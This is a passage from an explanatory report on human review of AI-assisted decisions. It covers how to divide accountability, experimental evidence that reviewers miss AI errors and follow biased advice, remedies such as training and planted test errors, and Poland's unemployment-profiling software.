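Naming a responsible person gives that person a reason to ask awkward questions before the system goes live. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the senior managers regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have an interest in telling their regulator this, and the survey was not about AI, but the mechanism is plausible. A manager who may have to prove that she took reasonable steps will want test results in writing. Naming someone also gives a tribunal or other forum a person to question, instead of a series of departments that each say another one made the decision.

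One objection is that naming a responsible person only shifts blame if that person has no budget or power to stop the system. The welfare office could register a middle manager as owner, refuse her request for more reviewers and dismiss her after a scandal. She would then be a "moral crumple zone," someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. The threat of punishment can also make people defensive, because an owner who expects to lose her job over any error has a reason not to look for errors.

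The objection is strong against Australia's standard, which guarantees the owner neither money nor the power to stop the system. It is weaker against the British regime, because a senior manager who was refused money could use the refusal as evidence of having taken reasonable steps, and the regulator could then question whoever refused. So naming a responsible person is worthwhile if that person can say no and the rules protect them when they are overruled. Otherwise, it would be fairer to hold the organisation responsible.

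### Dividing the duties without leaving a gap

No single person can both read the files and control the budget, so the duties have to be divided. One workable approach for the welfare office is to base each party's duties on what that party can see and change.

| | Accountable owner | Reviewer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for | The choice to use the software, the caseload and the decision to keep using it | Her own judgement on each claim, given the time and documents she had | The design, its stated limits and every update |
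| Needs to see | Error rates, reversals and complaints across all claims | The evidence behind each flag | How the software performs in real use |
| Can stop | The whole application | One decision | A faulty version |
| Could lose | Her post or bonus | Her job, if she was careless | The contract, and damages |

Gaps appear where one party's duty ends and another's begins. Suppose the provider releases an update in May that makes the software flag seasonal workers. The provider tested the update on winter data and says the office should have checked it locally. The owner says nobody told her about the update. The official reversed six flags in a week but had nowhere to report the pattern. The fruit picker still has no money, and each of the three parties has a partial excuse.

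Three rules would close most of this gap. The first is that the owner holds any duty the office hasn't assigned to someone else. The British regime similarly requires firms to map their managers' responsibilities to show that there are no gaps. It also holds each manager who shares a responsibility accountable for all of it. If the Australian standard adopted that rule, people who split a role would each be accountable for the whole role.

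Second, both sides of each handover need duties. The contract should require the provider to announce updates and the owner to test them before use. The official should have to report repeated errors, and the owner should have to reply by a fixed date. When an owner leaves, her successor should receive the open complaints and test results.

The third rule is that the office should restore the claimant's money first, then recover its costs from the provider if the update was at fault, so that she is kept out of their argument. Courts often do the same when several parties cause the same harm, by letting the injured person claim the full amount from any one of them. The owner still has to explain what happened, but the fruit picker can pay her rent without waiting for the explanation.

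## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

No matter how an office divides these duties, it relies on the official to notice when a flag is wrong. Researchers test whether people notice such errors by deliberately giving them some wrong recommendations and recording what they decide.

These experiments can measure a reviewer's accuracy with AI or her detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs she catches. Her accuracy is a poor guide to her detection rate. Suppose the welfare office tests an official on 100 flagged claims, and the software is wrong about 10 of them. If she approves every flag, she is right 90% of the time but has caught none of the errors. If she reverses five of the wrong flags and mistakenly reverses five correct ones, she is still right 90% of the time, but she has caught half the errors.

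Correcting unfair outputs is even harder, because unfairness is often visible only across many decisions. A flag on any one fruit picker may look reasonable, even if the software flags fruit pickers three times as often as office workers with similar finances.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial of how far physicians defer to ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All the physicians had trained in using AI and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Some received advice that contained errors, and others received error-free advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, reports that the errors still misled the physicians.

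The trial gives reason not to rely on training alone, but it can't show whether training helped, because every physician had it. It also compared wrong advice with right advice, so physicians who did worse with wrong advice may have been misled by it, or may only have lacked the help that right advice gave the others.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of 223 health professionals, separates these explanations by including a baseline. Wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than that baseline, so it did harm rather than just failing to help. Liu and colleagues write that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, but the figure probably refers to odds, since someone who is right half the time can't become ten times as likely to be right.

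*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an earlier randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. These explanations can show which part of an image influenced the software, but clinicians still have to judge whether that part should matter.

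### How far expertise protects

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents. Each resident read reports of 15 fictional breast scans, along with an AI estimate of the cancer risk for each scan. Across the group, half of the estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

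Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their score fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year scored 90.7% with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. The senior residents also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

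This is more encouraging than a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, one of the studies Sánchez appraised. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with AI suggestions. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.

The tasks may explain much of the difference. The residents read a description that already listed the findings, so a wrong estimate visibly conflicted with the text. Someone reading a mammogram has to find the abnormality and then interpret it, and a suggestion can influence both steps. The newer study is also small, with ten residents in each group.

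All the senior residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so their advantage may come from that experience rather than from their years of training. If so, the welfare office would do better to give seasonal workers' files to someone who knows how farms pay their staff than to whoever has worked at the office longest.

### People judging a chatbot's answers

Many people now use AI for questions they couldn't answer themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

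People first answered each question alone. They then discussed it with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and were allowed to change their answer. They knew the chatbot was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot's initial answer was right for exactly three of the four questions each person got.

People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its initial answer.

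The paper's counts show that people lost ground when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. This happened 192 times, once for each person, and people reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. That is a detection rate of 37.5%, below the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

Even this figure overstates how often people exposed errors by questioning the chatbot. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer and did not clearly contradict itself afterwards. In 12 others, the person learned nothing useful from the chatbot, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or seems to have chosen it by accident. In the remaining 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the chatbot told them, so active questioning exposed about 21% of the errors.

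People also ended up rejecting about 18% of the chatbot's right answers. Across all the questions, catching errors raised their accuracy by 9.4 percentage points and rejecting right answers lowered it by 13.4, so they were four points less accurate than the chatbot.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web. Searching made them more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would produce this result. An official who reads "undeclared income suspected" before she opens a file may likewise look for signs of undeclared income.

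### How many errors reviewers caught

Experiments that give reviewers deliberately wrong advice provide a rough detection rate, because a reviewer who still reaches the right answer has not followed the error. Comparable figures from real workplaces are rare, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe one from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Assessors found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of these, 67 reached the patient's final record, so the clinicians apparently kept out the other 48.

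| Study | Who checked the AI | Share of errors they avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Senior radiology residents | 89% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Junior radiology residents | 45% |
| Kenyan clinics | Primary-care clinicians | 42% |
| Recchia and colleagues | People without specialist knowledge | 38% |

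Four of the five groups missed more than half of the errors, though their rates aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ and some errors are far more obvious than others.

The same figures are also evidence that reviewers can be useful. The AI was wrong in all of these cases, so a hospital that let it decide alone would have made every error. Even the junior residents avoided nearly half of them, and the senior residents avoided almost all.

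Errors that reviewers miss don't always cause measurable harm. A later trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients found no significant difference between groups in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators linked to the AI.

### Correcting unfair recommendations

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct a biased AI. The experiment recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

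The 528 applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

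The warning seemed to make little difference. People were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and rated the two equally fair.

The professionals didn't follow either AI closely. When the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, their conference paper on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would help. They conclude that it describes their results better than automation bias does.

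Being sceptical did not make the professionals good at spotting errors. Bankers with the generic AI lent 100 points at a time and got back 110 on average, while the applicants it recommended would have repaid 120. Bankers without AI got back 109, which was no better than choosing at random. Recruiters with the generic AI picked people who managed 60 sums on average, while the people it recommended would have managed 65.

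But these comparisons probably overstate how well the AI would do with new applicants, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 applicants whom the professionals later judged.

The generic AI still influenced who got chosen. Professionals working alone tended to favour women, and the AI's grades shifted their choices towards men. The published accounts differ on how far the choices shifted. The report's summary and the conference paper describe a new bias against women, while the detailed analysis describes a smaller bias against men. But the analysis also found that, among male professionals, a bias against men became a bias against women.

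The effect on nationality bias was clearer. Professionals became less likely to choose Italians when they used the generic AI, and the change was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they worked alone.

Human review also reduced the benefit of the fair AI. Using it removed the overall gender bias, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. People's own preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with an AI as without one. A deployer that tests only its software for discrimination could therefore miss discrimination by its reviewers.

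How much the professionals said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it, so an office can't find out how its reviewers behave just by asking them.

People followed biased advice much more readily in an American study. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs with recommendations from AI systems that had different degrees of racial bias. According to HR Dive, people who had no AI or a neutral one chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that they followed a severely biased AI's picks about 90% of the time.

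The experiments differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap between 55% and 90%. The European professionals, for example, had money at stake and had just seen a table of their own preferences next to the AI's. But in both experiments, biased advice moved people's choices in the direction of the bias. The American participants resisted a little when the bias was severe, but not nearly enough to cancel it.

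### When a person and an AI do better together

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Recchia and colleagues note in their summary of the analysis that the studies from 2022 and 2023 did not show this overall loss. Results also varied widely between situations.

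| Situation | Typical result of working together |
|---|---|
| The AI is better than the person | Worse than the AI alone |
| The person is better than the AI | Better than either alone |
| The task is to make a decision | A loss, compared with the better of the two |
| The task is to create something, such as a text | A gain, compared with the better of the two |

Most review of AI outputs involves making decisions, often with software that an organisation bought to outperform its staff. Review therefore tends to happen under the conditions in which the meta-analysis found losses.

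The chatbot experiment helps explain why. People in it caught 37.5% of wrong answers and rejected 17.8% of right ones. The table below assumes those rates stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. Only the middle row describes the actual experiment.

| AI's accuracy | Gain from caught errors | Loss from rejected right answers | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15.0 points | 10.7 points | 64% |
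| 75% | 9.4 points | 13.4 points | 71% |
| 95% | 1.9 points | 16.9 points | 80% |

As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake. If they keep catching errors and rejecting correct answers at these rates, they stop being useful once the AI is correct about 68% of the time. Real reviewers would probably reject less of a better AI's output, but they would have to reject much less to remain useful.

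Some mistakes do more harm than others, however, so accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. If the official wrongly rejects a correct flag, the office overpays someone and may recover the money later. If she approves a wrong flag, the fruit picker may miss her rent. An office could reasonably accept a reviewer who lowers its overall accuracy if she catches enough wrong flags.

A trial with doctors fits the same pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of the 50 physicians in their trial access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and physicians with only their usual resources scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

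Since then, a trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks has found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A 2026 meta-analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite also found possible benefits from people working with language models, though these depended on the task and remained largely uncertain.

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from medical screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, the standard method. The AI also cut their reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths helped doctors find adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without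 it. Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with well-defined detection tasks like these, but that the evidence for open-ended diagnosis is much weaker.

These trials took place in clinics with real patients, which makes them more persuasive than most of the experiments above. But they compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't, so they show that AI helped doctors without showing how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors caught.

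A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues is closer to that question. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or unaided people. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Part of the success could be explained by people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Recchia and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

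The fruit picker's payslips would give the official this kind of knowledge. However good the software becomes, it can't use a document it was never given.

### What changes outside the laboratory

Errors are much more common in these experiments than they should be at work. The AI was wrong half the time for the radiology residents and a quarter of the time in the chatbot study. Researchers use high error rates because rare errors take too many trials to study. If software is wrong about 1% of claims, an official has to review 1,000 claims to see about ten errors. But frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert, so reviewers at work could catch a smaller share of errors.

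The volunteers also had more time than many reviewers get. In the chatbot study, people spent about seven minutes on each question, compared with the official's 90 seconds.

Other differences could make real reviewers better than those in the experiments. An official can sometimes phone a claimant or ask a colleague, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only six facts about each applicant, plus any grades from the AI. Many of the tools tested were simulations or are now out of date. A newer model might make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but those that remained could be harder to spot.

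It is hard to predict how real consequences would change behaviour. No patient depended on the residents' answers, and the professionals earned only a few euros from their choices. A doctor who could lose her licence may check more carefully, or may avoid overrides that she would have to defend.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants and found that these professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without such feedback, reviewers have little chance to learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

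Short experiments can't show what happens to reviewers over months or years. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviewed, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI help fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors began using AI routinely. Something else may have changed over the same period, so the study doesn't prove that AI eroded their skills. If AI did erode them, reviewers who pass a test when the software arrives could fail the same test a year later.

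## Experiments on ways to improve human review

Most proposed remedies try to make reviewers think harder before they agree with the software. These remedies are worthwhile if they lead reviewers to catch more wrong flags, but each file may take longer, and reviewers who become more suspicious may also reject more correct flags.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to hide the software's recommendation until the official has read the file and recorded her own view, which should reduce confirmation bias. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think about a case before they can continue.

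Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this remedy on 48 physicians and final-year medical students in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Participants listened to heart recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0% on the last ten. Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. The others saw the AI's answer first.

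Judging first showed no sign of helping. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so each participant's accuracy there was also the rate at which they detected its errors. It was 52% for people who had judged first and 65% for the others. With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance.

Among the participants who judged first, initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the start. But once the AI began to fail, their answers were less accurate after they saw its advice than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people doubted themselves rather than the AI, which had reportedly scored 96% in earlier testing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

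Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can also make less use of good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second and 75% without it. The three-point difference could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

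The remedy also takes extra time, since the official has to consider each claim twice. But using it on a sample of claims gives her practice at judging without help and creates a record of every time she changed her answer because of the software. If her first answers are right more often than her final ones, the office knows that the software is making her decisions less accurate.

### Prompts that ask for reflection

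Other forcing functions interrupt the reviewer with a question, and their results vary with the task and the question. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of where to place AI summaries in online shops, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that study, three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

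Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts for reviewers on a task closer to supervising an AI agent. They gave 214 people five writing jobs, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompts.

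People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who got no prompts, so the abstract's statement that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" overstates the result. In the paper's adjusted analysis, that prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt, which contradicts the simpler comparison.

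The prompts didn't significantly increase people's overall workload. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, though they performed worse when using them. An office that chose its prompts based on which ones officials liked could easily choose the wrong ones.

### Training that covers the AI's mistakes

A much simpler prompt is to put the word "Verify" next to each recommendation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka tested this and two other remedies, adding a second person and improving training. In the study, 144 students worked on simulated flights, alone or in pairs. A computer aid signaled when to respond to events, but six of its instructions contradicted the other instruments, which the students knew were always right.

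The word "Verify" made no difference, and neither did a second person. The training did:

| What the training told students | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 | 36% |
| They must check them | 3.31 | 45% |
| They must check them, because people tend to rely too much on such aids and make particular kinds of error | 2.59 | 57% |

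Only the last version of the training made a statistically significant difference. It required little more than a longer briefing, so it is one of the easiest remedies to adopt. But none of the training helped students notice events that the aid had failed to mention. The students also started work soon after the briefing, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for months.

Reviewers can also encounter the software's mistakes during training. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience failures of a decision aid before they used it in a simulated control room. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The welfare office could train officials on old flags that a tribunal overturned. An official who worked through the fruit picker's case would learn both that the software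 can be wrong and what a seasonal payslip looks like.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation should let the official check the software's reasoning instead of trusting its conclusion. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took people less effort than solving the problem themselves.

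The two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fit this account. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. In both tasks, people could check the answers from the information in front of them. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most. Partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, reduced it less but were still better than no explanation.

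*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with AI predictions accompanied by explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when they had explanations, but much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Their accuracy didn't meaningfully change, and the most persuasive explanations also slowed them down.

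For the welfare office, a good explanation might put the tax record beside the declared income and highlight the months that don't match. The official could then quickly see that the claimant earns most of her money between June and September. A well-written paragraph about "irregular income patterns" would take longer to read and give the official nothing to check.

In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI from case to case, but that this alone did not make their decisions more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. Scores can direct an official to doubtful claims, but they will steer her away from errors that the software makes with high confidence.

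### Accountability for results and for reasoning

Accountability changes a reviewer's reasons for paying attention, unlike the remedies above, which change what she sees or knows. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar flight simulation to test whether it matters what people are accountable for. They made some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower things, such as how fast they responded. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of automation bias. Accountability for speed did not have this benefit, which is a concern for offices that judge officials by the number of files they close.

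The result was harder to reproduce with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, perhaps because the pilots already felt responsible for the aircraft. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, whichever group they were in. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise associates a sense of accountability with more checking and fewer errors. These are correlations, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

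Accountability did help in a test with a less reliable decision aid. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on identifying enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

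An official can be held accountable for results, which means answering for whether a decision was right, or for process, which means showing what evidence she considered and why it persuaded her. Process accountability is fairer when luck matters, because an official can reason well from a misleading file and still be wrong. Her supervisor can also judge her reasoning the same day, whereas the office may not learn for months that a flag was wrong.

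But explaining one's reasoning doesn't reliably improve it. In *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) expected that having to justify judgements would help with some and hinder others, but it didn't affect accuracy in either case. The study didn't involve AI. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources with an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. Those people shared more with the agent, which is evidence of better cooperation but doesn't show that they would have noticed if the agent had made a mistake.

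Accountability can also lead people to worse decisions if it makes one choice look better than the other. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which a human resources evaluator could see how much some workers relied on AI. Workers who worry about looking dependent have a reason to reject good advice along with the bad. Sterz and colleagues warned that requiring officials to file reports only after overrides creates the opposite pressure, to accept the AI's advice. If the office wants written reasons, it should ask for them on a random sample of approvals as well as on overrides.

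### Keeping the ability to disagree

The kind of help an AI routinely gives may affect whether people catch its errors later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the systems that gave direct answers later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola doesn't give the size of the effect in this account. If the effect holds in offices, a trial that measures only how quickly officials close files in the first month will favour the design that later leaves them least able to catch errors.

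Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. The fall in doctors' unaided performance at colonoscopies after they began using AI may be an example. Pilots face the same risk, so the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let them fly by hand when conditions allow.

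*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organisations deploying AI agents rotate reviewers before their attention fades, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills in the underlying job. The paper bases these recommendations on decades of automation research but doesn't test them. There is some indirect evidence that practising without AI helps. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites research in which people who wrote essays on their own before using AI had better recall, and wrote better essays once they had AI, than people who had relied on it from the start. Writing an essay is very different from checking a benefit claim, though the mechanism could be similar.

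The welfare office could have each official assess claims without the software for one day a month. An official who works 20 days a month would spend 5% of her time this way and would finish fewer claims that day. But the office would learn how accurate she is alone, which it needs to know to tell whether the software helps her.

### The reviewer's screen and job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers to help design their own tools. Four groups of experts in psychology or computer science first oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check its grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they learned where the AI tended to go wrong, or focused on borderline grades.

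The groups then built paper models of the screens they wanted. They asked to know exactly what their role was, to see how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful and to exchange views with colleagues. Faas and colleagues used these requests and research on what makes work satisfying to derive twelve points for designers to consider. They didn't measure whether the new designs would help reviewers catch more errors. Still, bored and frustrated reviewers are unlikely to stay alert, and the participants' wish to understand the AI's weaknesses matches the one kind of training that worked in Skitka's experiment.

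According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, keeping people vigilant costs more as errors become rarer, so organisations benefit from AI whose strengths and weaknesses are predictable. An official who knows that the software handles salaried workers well and seasonal workers badly can focus on the seasonal workers.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test whether any of these remedies works for its own staff by inserting known mistakes, called seeded errors, into their normal work and counting how many they catch. The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues used this method in an experiment. As Sánchez describes it, the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly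 when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

Seeding has also long been used outside the laboratory. Airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real passengers' bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test. The evidence for the other remedies above comes mostly from laboratories, simulators and online studies. Some of those studies recruited physicians or pilots, but their decisions did not affect real patients or passengers.

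At the welfare office, a small team outside the review unit could take old flags that proved wrong, change the names and dates, and attach them to invented claimants. The payment system must recognise these claims so that it never sends letters or moves money for them. The office should tell officials that it plants errors, without saying when, and show them the right answer afterwards.

If ten officials each get one planted claim a day for 20 days, the office has 200. At 90 seconds each, they take five hours of staff time in total. Suppose the officials catch 120, a detection rate of 60%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives:

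1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.068, or about 7 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. The range depends heavily on the number of planted claims:

| Planted claims | Caught | Likely range of the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 81% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 74% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

The first row shows what the office would know about a single official after a month, which is far too little to discipline or reward her. The formula also treats all 200 results as independent, although some officials are better than others. A correlation of even 0.05 between results from the same official would widen the range for the whole office to roughly 50% to 70%. Adding more officials would narrow the range more than adding claims for the same ten.

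The office should include some flags it has confirmed are correct, because an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It should also report serious errors separately. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures. For example, reviewers might catch most small miscalculations and still approve a flag that would leave a family with no income.

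Planted errors test reviewers only on the mistakes that someone thought to plant. Too many planted errors can also change how reviewers behave. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this problem in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using mammograms from a group in which half the women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. One planted claim among 300 should have much less effect.

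Errors that are too dangerous to plant in real work can be tested in simulation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a realistic simulation of an intensive care unit in which an AI tool gave unsafe advice, such as a large increase in drugs that raise blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. Clinicians could reject the advice or ask a senior colleague for help, so the test covered how people worked together as well as what one person noticed.

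Once an office has measured its detection rate, it can compare remedies. It might train half its officials on overturned flags and train the rest later. To have a good chance of picking up a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 planted claims in each group, and more if officials differ much from one another. With ten officials and one planted claim each per day, the trial would take at least 70 working days.

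## Records of human review in systems already in use

Records of ordinary review work usually show how often people changed the software's output, and sometimes how long they took and what their managers rewarded. They rarely show how many errors the reviewers should have caught, which an office knows when it plants the errors itself.

### Unemployment profiles in Poland

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software used 24 facts about each person, eight from registration and the rest from an interview at a computer. People in the second profile got most of the resources. The third included people with chronic illnesses, disabilities or addictions, and job centres offered them very little in practice. HIIG, an internet research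 institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

The government introduced the software as an advisory tool, and clerks could refuse its result. According to early figures, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason for so few refusals was that clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

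The figure may understate the clerks' influence. During the interview, a clerk had to match each person's account of their main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 listed options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option, and the system would have recorded no override. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied by local office. In many offices the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its output was one part of a broader assessment. Clerks sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person.

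Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, studied how the Polish caseworkers oversaw the software. She argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. Government policy, office organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped what the caseworkers did. These influences matter when choosing a remedy, because training about automation bias won't help a clerk who has noticed a mistake but is afraid to correct it.

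Unemployed people couldn't easily correct mistakes themselves either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived them of a right of appeal. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective. It also found the system potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile.

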